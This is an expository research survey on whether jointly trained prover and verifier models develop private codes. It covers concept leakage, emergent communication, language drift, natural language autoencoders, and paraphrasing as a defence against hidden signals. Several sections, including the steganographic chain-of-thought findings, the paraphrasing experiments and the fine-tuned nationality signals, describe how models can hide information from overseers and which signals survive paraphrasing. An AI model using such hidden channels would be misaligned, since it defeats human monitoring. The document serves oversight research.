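A patch of pixels has no agreed meaning, so an overseer has to guess why it mattered. A fixed vocabulary can replace pixels with named concepts, and a separate network, the extractor, scores every input on every concept. The prover only chooses which scores the verifier receives. It cannot add a concept or change a score, because the extractor is frozen during training.

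With a fixed vocabulary, the prover can't invent symbols, but it could put existing ones to new uses, such as pointing to "wood" whenever the answer is "cat". Berkant Turan and colleagues tried this restriction on large image collections in *Neural Concept Verifier*, presented at a machine learning conference in 2026. Their system keeps the helpful prover, the adversary and the verifier of the Merlin-Arthur game, but the provers select concepts instead of pixels.

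### From pixels to phrases

For photographs, the vocabulary is the 10,000 most frequent one- and two-word phrases from a large collection of image captions. The extractor is CLIP, a pretrained model that turns images and text into lists of numbers. A phrase's score is the similarity between its list and the image's list. A photo of a mug might score 0.25 for "coffee" and 0.10 for "rodeo".

The helpful prover reads all 10,000 scores and selects 32. The adversary selects its own 32, and the scores a prover leaves out are set to zero. While the provers learn, they multiply the scores by adjustable weights, and the verifier stays fixed. When the verifier learns, each prover selects the scores with its 32 largest weights, and the verifier receives those scores unweighted. A prover therefore can't teach the verifier a code based on the weights' values.

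Many earlier concept-based systems used a linear verifier, which adds up the concepts with a fixed weight for each. Such a verifier is easy to inspect but can't express some simple rules. In a toy test with perfect concept labels, a linear model identified images containing exactly one blue shape with 67.7% accuracy, while a small nonlinear network reached 98.2%. The researchers therefore chose a nonlinear verifier, but this means the overseer can no longer read off how much each concept counted, and a more flexible verifier can decode more complicated signals.

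The experiments also used CLEVR-Hans, a set of computer-drawn scenes with three or seven classes. The extractor for these scenes discovers 64 features without human labels, and the prover shows 12 of them. These features have no names until a person works out what they respond to.

| Task | Completeness with pixels | Completeness with concepts | Soundness with pixels | Soundness with concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
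| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 15.3% | 83.3% | 96.3% | 99.99% |
| ImageNet (1,000 kinds of object) | 35.1% | 67.0% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| COCOLogic (logical rules about photos) | 42.6% | 75.4% | 97.7% | 97.9% |
| CLEVR-Hans, three classes | 96.6% | 98.9% | 99.99% | 100% |
| CLEVR-Hans, seven classes | 97.6% | 97.9% | 99.9% | 100% |

The comparison favours concepts because each phrase score summarises the whole image after CLIP has processed it, while a pixel gives one colour, and on CIFAR-100 the pixel prover could show only 32 of an image's 1,024 pixels. A comparison with a verifier that received all 10,000 scores is more informative. That verifier reached 86.0% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 77.1% on ImageNet. Cutting the message to 32 scores lowered accuracy by less than three points on CIFAR-100 and ten on ImageNet.

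High soundness is of little use without high completeness, because a verifier that always answers "don't know" is perfectly sound. The pixel verifier for CIFAR-100 came close to doing this.

The vocabulary alone did not produce the high soundness. When the researchers removed the adversary from the verifier's training and kept the same 10,000 phrases, soundness fell to 37.9% on CIFAR-100 and 10.4% on ImageNet, while completeness stayed high. This shows that a list of familiar phrases gives little protection against a prover that chooses freely among them. It doesn't prove that these provers and verifiers used a code, since an adversary can also mislead a naive verifier with honest scores, for example by showing only the background of a photo.

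### How many selections remain

A prover that chooses 32 phrases from 10,000 has about 3.6 × 10⁹² possible selections, which gives a capacity of 307 bits before counting the scores. Choosing 32 of 1,024 pixels gives 202 bits, so on CIFAR-100 the switch from pixels to concepts gave the prover more choice. In CLEVR-Hans, choosing 12 of 64 features allows 3.3 trillion selections, or 41.6 bits.

The researchers also varied the number of phrases the prover shows.

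| Phrases shown | Capacity of the selection in bits | Completeness on CIFAR-100 | Completeness on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 49 | 69.3% | 56.0% |
| 8 | 91 | 71.2% | 61.0% |
| 16 | 168 | 81.8% | 64.6% |
| 32 | 307 | 83.3% | 67.0% |
| 64 | 554 | 84.0% | 69.0% |

Soundness stayed above 99.8% throughout. (The CIFAR-100 result for eight phrases is unreliable, because it varied by 22 points between training runs.)

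Naming one of 100 classes takes 6.6 bits and naming one of 1,000 takes 10, so even four phrases can carry far more information than a code for the verdict needs. Yet accuracy fell as the selections shrank. A pair with a perfect code would have avoided this loss, since the prover reads all 10,000 scores and could have signalled its own answer with four phrases. The decline is therefore mild evidence that these pairs relied on the scores, though small selections may simply be harder to train with.

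The Merlin-Arthur bound gives no usable figure here because its worst case grows with the number of possible selections, and the researchers do not calculate it.

### Shortcuts in the data

The researchers also tested whether the game discourages shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the class in the training data but not elsewhere. In one version of CLEVR-Hans, grey cubes are associated with a particular class in the training data but not in the test data. The comparison model has the same concepts and a nonlinear classifier, but no provers.

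| Share of training scenes without the shortcut | Three classes, no provers | Three classes, with provers | Seven classes, no provers | Seven classes, with provers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.0% | 94.2% | 90.7% | 92.2% |
| 1% | 94.8% | 97.1% | 92.7% | 94.7% |
| 5% | 96.1% | 98.9% | 95.2% | 96.2% |
| 20% | 98.1% | 98.8% | 97.0% | 97.7% |

With about a hundred counterexamples, the game helped the verifier drop the shortcut. Without any counterexamples, the game made little difference, because the adversary can't break a correlation that holds throughout the training data. A verifier that relies on grey cubes has learnt a bad rule rather than a private code.

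### What the names leave out

For images of cowboy hats, the helpful prover most often chose the phrases "fedora", "cowgirl", "rodeo", "southwestern" and "boots". The verifier also receives the image's score for each chosen phrase. Every image has a score for every phrase, so the prover can choose "rodeo" because its score is high, low, or an informative value in between. An overseer who reads only the phrases cannot tell which of these reasons applies, even if the phrases look like a sensible explanation.

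The prover can't easily send the verdict through the names alone, because the adversary could select the same five phrases for a photo of a candle. Soundness near 100% therefore suggests that the verifier checks the scores, at least against the trained adversary. It does not show that the verifier treats the "rodeo" score as evidence about rodeos. The prover could send real evidence in a private code and still pass the soundness test, as with the scrambled coordinates in the plus-sign task.

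Some of the lists are odd, such as the one for candles, where the most frequent phrases were "candle", "candles", "advent", "yen" and "cover". Odd choices don't prove there is a code, since a linear model trained on the same vocabulary without provers picked "wei" for candles. A separate problem is that the researchers deliberately left class names like "candle" in the vocabulary, so the message can come close to stating the verdict. The overseer can read such a message but learns little about why the verdict is right.

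The experiments measured accuracy and soundness but did not directly test for private codes. One such test would be to swap in a verifier from another training run. Another would be to check whether a person or a separate model could name the class from the 32 phrases without their scores.

### How scores carry extra information

Researchers have studied this problem more closely in concept bottleneck models, which have two parts. A concept predictor estimates the probability of each concept in an image, such as "black wings", and a label predictor then names the species from those estimates. The concept predictor corresponds to the prover and the label predictor to the verifier. A "soft" model passes on the probabilities, while a "hard" model passes on only a yes or no for each concept.

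*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) explains how soft concepts can carry a code, which researchers call concept leakage. Cats and dogs both have fur and tails, so these two concepts shouldn't separate them. But the concept predictor could give every cat 0.93 for fur and 0.92 for tail, and every dog the reverse. The label predictor could then tell them apart by checking which number was larger. The overseer would see two correct statements about the animal and no sign of the signal.

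Training the two parts together rewards this code. The concept loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, so lowering one correct estimate from 0.93 to 0.92 adds ln(0.93/0.92), or about 0.011. Telling two equally likely animals apart removes ln 2, or about 0.69, from the label loss. The code therefore lowers the total loss unless concept errors count more than 64 times as much as label errors. A smaller gap between the two estimates would add even less to the concept loss.

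Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that leakage can occur without joint training. They trained a network to judge whether a handwritten digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5, but used only images of other digits. The right answer to both questions was always "no", so it gave no information about whether a digit was odd or even. Yet a second network that received only the first network's two scores told odd digits from even ones with 69% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The scores varied from image to image, and this variation correlated with the main visual difference among the digits, which alone predicted odd or even with 86% accuracy.

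This case is the closer parallel to the frozen CLIP extractor, which took no part in any code between the provers and the verifier. The provers cannot adjust the extractor's scores, but the verifier can still learn from incidental differences in them. A "rodeo" score of 0.11 instead of 0.10 might help the verifier separate two kinds of fish, although the difference would mean nothing to a person.

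Leakage gets worse when the vocabulary lacks something the task needs. In another test, Mahinpei and colleagues drew three numbers at random and asked whether at least two were positive. The concepts covered only two of the numbers' signs. With true yes-or-no values for those two, the best possible accuracy is 75%, because when the signs differ, the answer depends on the third. A jointly trained soft model exceeded 90% by passing information about the missing sign through the scores for the other two.

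### Measuring concept leakage

*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) measures leakage as the share of uncertainty about the label that a predicted concept removes, minus the share that the concept's true value removes. Negative results count as zero. If a predicted "fur" score removes 15% of the uncertainty and the true value removes 10%, the leakage is 0.05. In the paper's comparison of several recent models, soft concepts leaked more than hard ones.

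*Measuring What Matters* (2026), using a similar measure, reports average leakage of 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck model and 0.098 for one that represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single probability. These figures come from one training run. A third model scored 0.002, but only because it predicted the label from the image, bypassing its concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) counts such a bypass as a form of leakage. A low score is therefore reassuring only if the label predictor relies on the concepts.

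Measuring leakage one concept at a time can also miss information encoded in the difference between scores. Suppose the fur and tail scores both rise and fall with the photo's brightness, but the fur score is slightly higher than the tail score exactly when the animal is a cat. Comparing the two scores would then identify a cat, even though either score alone would reveal almost nothing about the animal. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) avoids this problem by measuring all the concepts together. It defines leakage as I(*y*; *ĉ* | *c*), the information that the soft scores *ĉ* give about the label *y* beyond what the hard concepts *c* give.

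### What yes-or-no concepts cost

Havasi and colleagues compared soft and hard models on photos of 200 bird species, using 112 concepts such as wing colour and beak shape. The concept weight sets how much concept errors count in training relative to label errors.

| Model | All 112 concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, joint training, concept weight 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint training, concept weight 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
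| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, with each prediction informed by earlier ones | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The basic hard model scored 3.2 points lower than the best soft one. Most of that gap came from predicting each concept separately, which ignores that some concepts, such as fur and scales, don't occur together. The last model in the table predicts the concepts in sequence and takes earlier answers into account, which cut the gap to one point.

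In the second row, the model named the species almost as well as before, although its full list of concepts was almost never right. This is only weak evidence that the vocabulary lost its meaning, because a single wrong concept makes the whole list wrong. If errors were independent, a model that got each concept right 94% of the time would get all 112 right only 0.1% of the time.

Correcting the concepts gives better evidence. When Havasi and colleagues replaced predicted concepts with their true values, the hard models became more accurate, but the jointly trained soft models quickly became less accurate. True values should help a label predictor that uses the concepts as named, but they erase any extra information encoded in the decimals. Part of the drop may instead occur because the label predictor was trained on probabilities and rarely received exact zeros and ones.

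Hard concepts have become more useful since then. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), correcting one concept also updates the estimates for related ones. After five corrections, that model named 96.9% of the birds correctly, compared with 76.8% for a basic hard model.

Rounding each concept to yes or no is only part of the protection. Havasi and colleagues also trained the concept predictor and the species predictor in their hard models separately on human labels, so the concept predictor was not rewarded for making the species easier to predict. If they had trained the two together to predict the species, the 112 yes-or-no answers could have encoded it, because they can carry up to 112 bits and identifying one of 200 species takes only about 7.6.

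Even separately trained hard concepts can carry more information than their names suggest. Mahinpei and colleagues made meaningless concepts by dividing handwritten digits into two groups along random boundaries. They then trained networks to tell odd digits from even ones from these concepts alone.

| Number of random concepts | Accuracy with hard concepts | Accuracy with soft concepts |
|---|---|---|
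| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

None of these concepts means anything to a person, but 100 of them together describe a simple image quite well. A large vocabulary can therefore let a verifier infer things that no single concept names, even if every answer is an honest yes or no.

Havasi and colleagues suggest supplementing an incomplete vocabulary with unnamed yes-or-no values that the model learns for itself. This opens a channel that the overseer can't read, but the overseer knows where it is. The overseer can average these values out and measure the drop in accuracy to see how much the verdict depended on them.

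### When encoder and decoder learn the list together

In some explanation systems, the models create the vocabulary and the concepts are named afterwards. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation Transluce, describes one built to explain a language model's behaviour. An encoder (the prover) reads the language model's internal activity and passes a short list of concepts to a decoder (the verifier), which answers questions such as whether the model is using a secret hint.

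The list has 32,768 concepts, and the encoder passes on the 16 strongest for each token. The choice of concepts alone can carry up to about 196 bits per token, and the decoder also receives each concept's strength as a real number. Huang and colleagues first trained the encoder and decoder together on ordinary web text. The encoder processed the language model's activity on one stretch of text, and the decoder used the resulting concepts to predict what came next. They then froze the encoder and trained the decoder to answer questions.

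The encoder never sees the question, so it can't work out the answer and send it to the decoder. This is an advantage over the selectors in explanation protocols. But joint training still lets the encoder and decoder develop a shared meaning for each concept, and the later training lets the decoder learn more about how the encoder uses the concepts.

Huang and colleagues named each concept by collecting passages that strongly activated it and having a language model describe what they shared. For a random sample of 400 concepts, another model then used the descriptions to predict how active each concept would be on new passages. The average match between predicted and actual activity improved with more training, then levelled off. This checks whether a name describes when the encoder uses a concept, but not how the decoder interprets it.

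In one example, the language model had been told that a user had male-pattern genetics, and the decoder had to identify which gender the model assumed. The relevant concepts included two labelled as the names "Jeff" and "Luis". A person can guess the connection, but the user's gender isn't stated in either label.

In another test, the decoder attributed the language model's refusals of harmful requests to concern about legal liability about half the time. Huang and colleagues point out that in 48 of 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a label that mentioned legal contexts. But the label begins with "tokens like '.'", so the concept may have been responding partly to full stops. They don't report how often it was active for harmless requests, which would help to show what it was responding to.

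A similar claim about arithmetic has better support. When the language model wrongly judged 9.11 to be larger than 9.9, the decoder sometimes mentioned dates, and concepts labelled as dates were active in over 90% of such comparisons. Earlier research found that suppressing date-related neurons corrected this error, so the label matched something that affected the answer.

Huang and colleagues also tried a vocabulary trained without the decoder, taken from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a list of concepts by reconstructing a model's internal activity. When they planted a known concept in the language model, this vocabulary produced more relevant labels than the jointly trained one. But a decoder restricted to it did poorly at identifying the language model's assumptions about users. They call the concepts in their own system legible to the decoder, which they consider only a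 very rough proxy for a human reader.

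## Do words keep their ordinary meaning when both models are trained together?

A vocabulary list controls which symbols a prover can send, but joint training can change what those symbols stand for. Researchers in emergent communication study how this happens by giving two networks meaningless symbols and a task to solve together, then examining the language that develops.

*Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) describes a guessing game with 64 objects, one for each combination of four colours, four shapes and four styles. An answerer (the prover) sees an object, such as a green dotted square. A questioner (the verifier) must name two of its attributes, such as colour and shape, and only the questioner knows which two. In each of two rounds, the questioner sends one symbol and the answerer replies with one. Both get a reward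 of 1 if the final guess is right and −10 if it is wrong.

The researchers trained pairs on 80% of the objects and tested them on the rest.

| Questioner's symbols | Answerer's symbols | Answerer remembers round one | Possible pairs of replies | Correct on new objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Yes | 4,096 | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | Yes | 144 | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | No | 16 | 74.4% |

All three designs reached 100% on the training objects, so the reward did not favor one kind of language over another.

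With 64 symbols, the answerer's two replies mostly didn't depend on the questions. Together they formed a code for the whole object. There were more codes than objects, so a filled red triangle could be 14 then 31, or 40 then 1. The two models had no shared code for new objects, which explains the low score.

The pair didn't give each colour, shape and style its own word, although twelve symbols were enough to do so. The questioner used its first symbol to indicate which two attributes it needed, and the answerer used its two replies together to identify one of the 16 possible combinations. The second reply meant nothing without the first, and the same symbol stood for different things in different tasks.

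In the last design, the answerer had four symbols and no memory, so it could not tell the two rounds apart. Each symbol therefore had to mean the same thing in both. The pair developed a regular language in which the questioner used one symbol to ask for the colour, another for the shape and another for the style. For example, reply 1 to the colour question always meant blue.

This experiment changed the vocabulary and the memory at once, so it cannot separate their effects. The test was also small, with only 78 cases from about 13 held-out objects and six tasks. Even if the language is regular, it may not be readable, because there are 3! ways to assign the question symbols and 4! ways to assign the replies to each question, which makes 82,944 equally good dictionaries. An overseer would still have to work out which one the pair was using, although 15 entries are much easier to decode than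 a separate code for every object.

### When the channel is too small

A smaller channel does not always produce a more regular language. Resnick, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Capacity, Bandwidth, and Compositionality in Emergent Language Learning*, had one network describe six concepts to another using a string of 19 to 25 bits. Each concept had ten possible values, so a complete code must distinguish a million combinations, which takes at least 20 bits. A regular code gives each concept its own four bits, for a total of 24.

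No network solved the task with 20 bits or fewer. With 24 bits, networks across nearly the whole range of sizes could learn a perfectly regular code. Larger networks also solved the task with fewer than 24 bits, which is possible only if concepts share bits. For example, a joint code for a pair of concepts needs 7 bits, which give 128 patterns for the pair's 100 combinations. Three such codes take 21 bits, but no group of bits stands for a single concept.

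A limit just above the minimum therefore rules out the code that an overseer could decode most easily. The regular code also has a drawback, because 24 bits allow about 16.8 messages for every meaning, which leaves roughly 4 bits of spare capacity.

Resnick and colleagues also expected the largest networks to memorise examples instead of learning a regular code. One network with 971,400 parameters did, getting every training example right and every validation example wrong. But such cases were rare, and they found no size above which irregular codes became normal. Their largest networks had about 1.5 million parameters, so the result may not hold for much larger language models.

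### Language drift

Language models already know English when joint training begins. *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (2020) describes the usual procedure, in which agents learn to predict the next word of human text and then train together to raise a task score. During the joint training, they gradually lose the grammar and meaning of the language they started with. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) call this language drift in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*. A prover might come to use "interesting" for positive reviews and "notable" for negative ones. Both are ordinary English words, so restricting the prover to a fixed list of such words would not prevent this.

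Rewarding fluent messages doesn't prevent words from drifting in meaning either. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, studied drift in a translation game, where the meaning should stay the same at every step and researchers can check the intermediate text. Training on the task reward alone made messages repetitive. Adding a reward for text to which a language model assigned high probability reduced the drift somewhat, but did not preserve the meaning, and the agents overused common grammatical words. The researchers therefore also used images to constrain the meaning.

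Lu and colleagues instead interrupt the drift by repeatedly copying a student model to make a teacher, training the teacher on the task, and then training the student to imitate a sample of the teacher's messages. The idea behind such methods is that a learner with limited examples picks up regular habits more easily than one-off conventions. In a simple signalling game and a translation game, the method reduced drift and improved task scores compared with the baselines. But it uses no information about what words mean, so a regular code that isn't English could probably survive it.

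Drift also affects current reasoning models. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) attributes it to training that rewards only a correct final answer, regardless of how the reasoning is worded. The drift changes what terms refer to as well as the style. A single model can develop its own meanings for words because it reads its own reasoning.

### Changing the listener

A new convention usually requires both models to change. If researchers freeze the verifier after it has learned from human text, it will keep interpreting "interesting" as before, and the prover gains little from giving the word a new meaning. In the digit experiments described earlier, training the predictor separately prevented most of the accuracy loss with an outside evaluator. Freezing the verifier is only a partial solution, because the prover can still search for words that happen to trigger a favorable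 verdict.

A code that only two models share becomes less useful if they change partners during training. But if the new partners are also learning, the whole group can settle on the same code.

Other-play, which Hu and colleagues proposed in the same work as their partner-swapping test, is meant to prevent arbitrary conventions. They illustrate the problem with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and get a reward only if they pull the same one. Nine levers give a reward of 1 and the tenth gives 0.9. A pair that trains together can settle on any of the nine and earn 1 every time. But strangers who have each settled on one of the nine match only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11. They would do better with the tenth lever, because it is the only one they can both single out without an agreement.

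Other-play finds this solution by shuffling the labels of equivalent options between partners during training. An agent that always pulls "lever 3" then rarely matches its partner, while agents that pull the odd lever always match. Hu and colleagues proved that if one agent uses this method, the other can't do better by using a different one. They also applied the method to Hanabi, a cooperative card game.

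The same shuffling would break the punctuation code. If training swapped the comma and the full stop for the predictor half the time, the predictor would decode it correctly only half the time. But swapping "superb" and "dreadful" would also destroy honest messages, so the overseer must decide which words count as equivalent. If the overseer listed only true synonyms, the 20 synonym pairs in the earlier 100-word example could no longer carry their 20 bits, and the explanation would keep its meaning.

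Without such a list, other-play removes too much. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) notes that removing arbitrary conventions doesn't settle what the agents should coordinate on instead. Agents trained to avoid conventions fail with partners that use them, according to *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024), and a person who reads English is such a partner.

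Off-belief learning, a related method, makes the receiver interpret every past message as if a chosen reference policy had sent it. If that policy picks punctuation at random, the receiver can infer nothing from a full stop. In principle, a reference policy that used words as English speakers do could lead the receiver to give messages their ordinary meaning.

### Banned words

Banning particular words restricts messages much less than listing the allowed ones. A 100-token message from a vocabulary of 50,000 can carry 1,561 bits. Banning 100 words reduces this by only 0.3 bits, whereas allowing only 100 words reduces it to 664 bits.

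Banning a word that helps the verifier also leaves the prover with a reason to find a replacement that the ban doesn't cover. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (Skaf and colleagues, 2025) reports that a language model penalised for using certain strings in its reasoning learned to use substitutes. For an overseer, this can be worse than no ban, because it hides a signal that was previously visible.

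### Sharing the writing with a weaker model

Tandem training discourages private language without needing a list of allowed or banned words. In *Tandem Training for Language Models*, West, Anderson and colleagues (2025) have a strong model write a solution, but at random points a frozen weaker model writes the next tokens instead. The strong model is rewarded only if the finished solution is correct. If it has invented an abbreviation that the weaker model can't follow, the weaker model is likely to continue badly and make the answer wrong. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the strong model learned to drop jargon and adapt its language while its accuracy stayed high.

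The weaker model cannot learn a new code because it is frozen. But it only has to continue the text, so its presence doesn't discourage word choices that make no difference to the solution. A strong model could still use "so" for one hidden value and "therefore" for another, and a verifier trained alongside it could learn to read the difference. If the weaker model wrote a quarter of the tokens, it would overwrite about a quarter of these signals, but the strong model could compensate by repeating them. The GSM8K result is evidence that tandem training discourages jargon, but a code in ordinary words, whether deliberate or accidental, is a different problem.

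### Describing a model's internal activity

Natural language autoencoders test more directly whether joint training creates private codes. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) start from an activation, the list of numbers that represents a language model's internal state at one layer and one token. A verbalizer (the prover) describes the activation in English. A reconstructor (the verifier) reads only the description and tries to reproduce the numbers. Both models train to reduce ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖², where *h* is the activation and *ĥ* is the reconstruction. The reported score is the share of variance explained, which is 0 for always guessing the average activation and 1 for a perfect reconstruction.

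The reconstruction score cannot show whether the words keep their meaning, as Denamganaï (2026) proves in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication*. Suppose the verbalizer swaps "dog" and "invoice" in everything it writes, and the reconstructor swaps them back before reading. The reconstructions and the score stay the same, but a person reading the text would be misled. The proof covers any one-to-one substitution of texts, however complicated.

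Any ordinary meaning the words keep must therefore come from something other than the reconstruction score. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both models on summaries written by Claude, then limit how much the verbalizer can change during joint training. In early experiments without the summaries, the text in some runs became garbled even as the reconstructions improved.

The researchers tested the finished system for private codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Each change lowered the reconstruction score only slightly, and the drop did not grow over training. This is good evidence against a code in the wording or the order, but a code in the content could survive all three changes. The descriptions often contain false details, such as the name of a historical source that the text never mentions. If the verbalizer named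 one source for one kind of activation and another for a different kind, the reconstructor could learn the pattern, and translation would not remove it. The researchers think that enough further training would probably produce hidden codes, although they have not seen this happen.

In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner (2026) showed that the reconstructions depend little on whether the descriptions are true. They started training one pair of models on normal summaries and another on deliberately false ones.

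| Starting summaries | Variance explained after training | Plausible claims before joint training | Plausible claims after joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

Joint training made the normal pair's claims less plausible. Most of the score may come from one accurate detail, the last word of the text, which is a simpler explanation than the false claims being a code. Even the false summaries usually quoted that word correctly, and a pair trained only on the paragraph about it reached 0.67.

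Joint training removes words that carry no information. When every starting summary ended with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage, the sentence disappeared within 100 training steps. The sentence was the same for every activation, so it used up part of a 150-token limit without helping the reconstructor.

Denamganaï looked for private conventions by replacing the reconstructor with one from a different model family. Each reconstructor used a description to rank short accounts of a conversation, one true and the rest altered in one or two claims. A score of 0% matches a baseline with no evidence, and 100% is a perfect ranking. For the system built on Qwen, the original reconstructor scored 17.8% and the outside one 18.1%, so there was no sign of a private convention. For the system built on Gemma, the original reconstructor scored 12.2 points higher than the outside one (interval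 4.5 to 19.9), which suggests a private convention. But when Denamganaï reworded the true accounts, the original reconstructor scored 18 points lower than the outside one, and this reversal remains unexplained.

In these tests, the descriptions were much better at showing which conversation an activation came from than at showing which claims about that conversation were true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) draws the same distinction. For an overseer, this weakness was a bigger obstacle than private codes. A language model that read the descriptions closed only 12% of the distance for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma, compared with 92–100% when it read the conversation itself.

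The descriptions can still help a reader outside the pair. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked the language model Qwen3-8B to identify a blog author's age group, the period of a book and an essay writer's native language. With almost every wording of the question, it did better from descriptions of its own activations than from the original text. The reader had not taken part in the joint training, so at least some of the words kept a meaning it could use. But the verbalizer started as a copy of Qwen3-8B, so this is a weaker test than one using a person or a model from another family as the reader.

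All of Bazzani and Mossing's measures improved during the first 100 steps of joint training, but some then fell while the reconstructions kept getting better.

The descriptions often contained false claims, so the researchers also tried rewarding true claims and penalizing false ones, as judged by another language model. The descriptions became vague and full of hedges when the researchers did this throughout training. Doing it only for 50 steps at the end made checkable claims substantially more accurate, but it also made the system less sensitive to concepts that the researchers had planted in the activations. The judge can check only claims that the original text confirms or contradicts, so this method doesn't directly correct claims about the model's unstated reasoning, which an overseer needs most.

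## Does paraphrasing remove hidden signals?

An overseer can have a paraphraser reword the prover's messages before the verifier reads them, instead of restricting their vocabulary. This should remove anything the paraphraser doesn't treat as part of the meaning.

In the 100-word explanation from earlier, 20 words each have an equally good synonym, so the prover can hide 20 bits. If the paraphraser picks a word from each pair at random, regardless of which one the prover wrote, all 20 bits are lost. Always using the same word from each pair would work just as well. But if the paraphraser consistently swapped the words, turning every "big" into "large" and every "large" into "big", the text would look different and still carry all 20 bits. The verifier would only have to learn the code in reverse.

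Real paraphrasers also leave much of the text unchanged. Suppose this one keeps the prover's word half the time and picks between the two options at random the other half. Each word then comes through unchanged 75% of the time and can carry only 0.19 bits, so the total for 20 words drops from 20 bits to 3.8. That 81% cut would badly slow down anyone smuggling out a file. But if the prover uses all 20 words to repeat a single yes or no, the verifier can take the majority and get the right answer about 99% of the time.

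### Format, wording and meaning

How much a paraphraser can remove depends on where the signal is. Anwar and colleagues distinguish between signals in the format (layout, spacing or look-alike characters), the wording (the choice between synonyms or sentence structures) and the meaning (which facts the message includes and how it interprets them).

Signals hidden in format are the easiest to remove in principle, since an ordinary program can convert every message to plain characters in one fixed layout. Paraphrasers are designed to remove signals in wording. A paraphraser that preserves a message's full meaning can't remove signals carried by that meaning. In the earlier example of a review with five sentences that each prove it is positive, a faithful paraphrase of the third sentence is still recognisably the third sentence, so it still reveals which one the prover chose.

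Paraphrasing works poorly against hidden signals in explanation protocols, where the selector signals through which words it shows. When the colour of a beer stood for the verdict, a paraphraser would have had to keep the colour, and so would have kept the signal.

The paraphraser also has to decide what counts as wording and what counts as meaning. If it replaces "$11,457" with "more than $11,000", it removes digits that could carry a hidden signal, but it also removes an exact figure that the verifier may need.

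### Three bits per kilobyte

Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt made the first systematic measurements of how well paraphrasing removes hidden messages in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (2023). Language models of the time were poor at hiding messages, so Roger and Greenblatt built the best hiding schemes they could as a stand-in for what later models might do. GPT-4 answered questions while a scheme hid a message in each answer, and the weaker GPT-3.5 then paraphrased the answer. The researchers measured how many hidden bits a decoder could still recover on average, and whether the answer was still good.

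No scheme for hiding signals got more than about 3 bits per kilobyte through the best paraphrasing. The paraphraser was much better at removing signals when it was given the question and told to keep only what was relevant to it. Without the question, it had no basis for dropping irrelevant details added to carry a signal.

At 3 bits per kilobyte, leaking a long secret takes a lot of text. A 256-bit encryption key would need about 85 kilobytes, or some 14,000 words. Roger and Greenblatt were mostly worried about long secrets, such as plans that AI systems build up over many documents. They suggested estimating how many bits a dangerous plan would need and keeping the leak well below that. But the answers in their main test were about 750 bytes long, so at 3 bits per kilobyte one answer can carry 2.25 bits, more than the one bit needed for a yes-or-no verdict.

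The figure describes only the schemes tested, so it isn't an upper limit on what any model could do. It may overstate what 2023 models could do, because the schemes ran as programs with many steps and the sender and receiver agreed on secret settings in advance. A more capable model with long training might exceed it if the model knew the irregularities of language better than the people who designed the schemes. The gap in ability between writer and paraphraser also matters. GPT-3.5 was one generation behind GPT-4, but a trusted paraphraser might one day be much further behind the prover.

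Having GPT-3.5 paraphrase GPT-4's output added only 5% to the cost at October 2023 prices, but made each answer take about 50% longer. Paraphrasing by a model that could see the question also slightly lowered the quality of answers, even those with nothing hidden in them.

### Six planted signals

A 2026 experiment by Anwar and colleagues provides the most direct evidence on where paraphrasing fails. It adapts the loan task from their test of openly readable signals, and nationality again determines every decision. The same model writes a summary of an application in one run and, in a separate run, reads a summary and decides whether the bank should accept or reject the application. The summary is not allowed to mention nationality, so the reader needs a hidden signal to exceed the accuracy of about 70% that is possible from the finances alone.

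For each of six hidden signals, two of each type, the researchers generated summaries that carried the signal and fine-tuned the model to write and read them. The fine-tuning data did not include the instructions describing the signal, so the model had to learn it from examples. After fine-tuning, the reader was right 100% of the time for all six signals.

They then put a paraphraser between writer and reader. The mild version had instructions, adapted from a test at Anthropic, to use a standard style but keep every detail. The aggressive version had explicit instructions to disrupt formatting, word choice and sentence structure. The table gives the reader's accuracy on 1,000 new summaries per signal, averaged over three training runs, and the share of summaries in which the aggressive paraphraser damaged the content.

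| Where the signal sat | Accuracy after mild paraphrasing | Accuracy after aggressive paraphrasing | Summaries damaged by aggressive paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format, first signal | 100% | 61% | 12% |
| Format, second signal | 96% | 74% | 12% |
| Wording, first signal | 84% | 38% | 24% |
| Wording, second signal | 50% | 52% | 16% |
| Meaning, first signal | 100% | 95% | 19% |
| Meaning, second signal | 100% | 100% | 14% |

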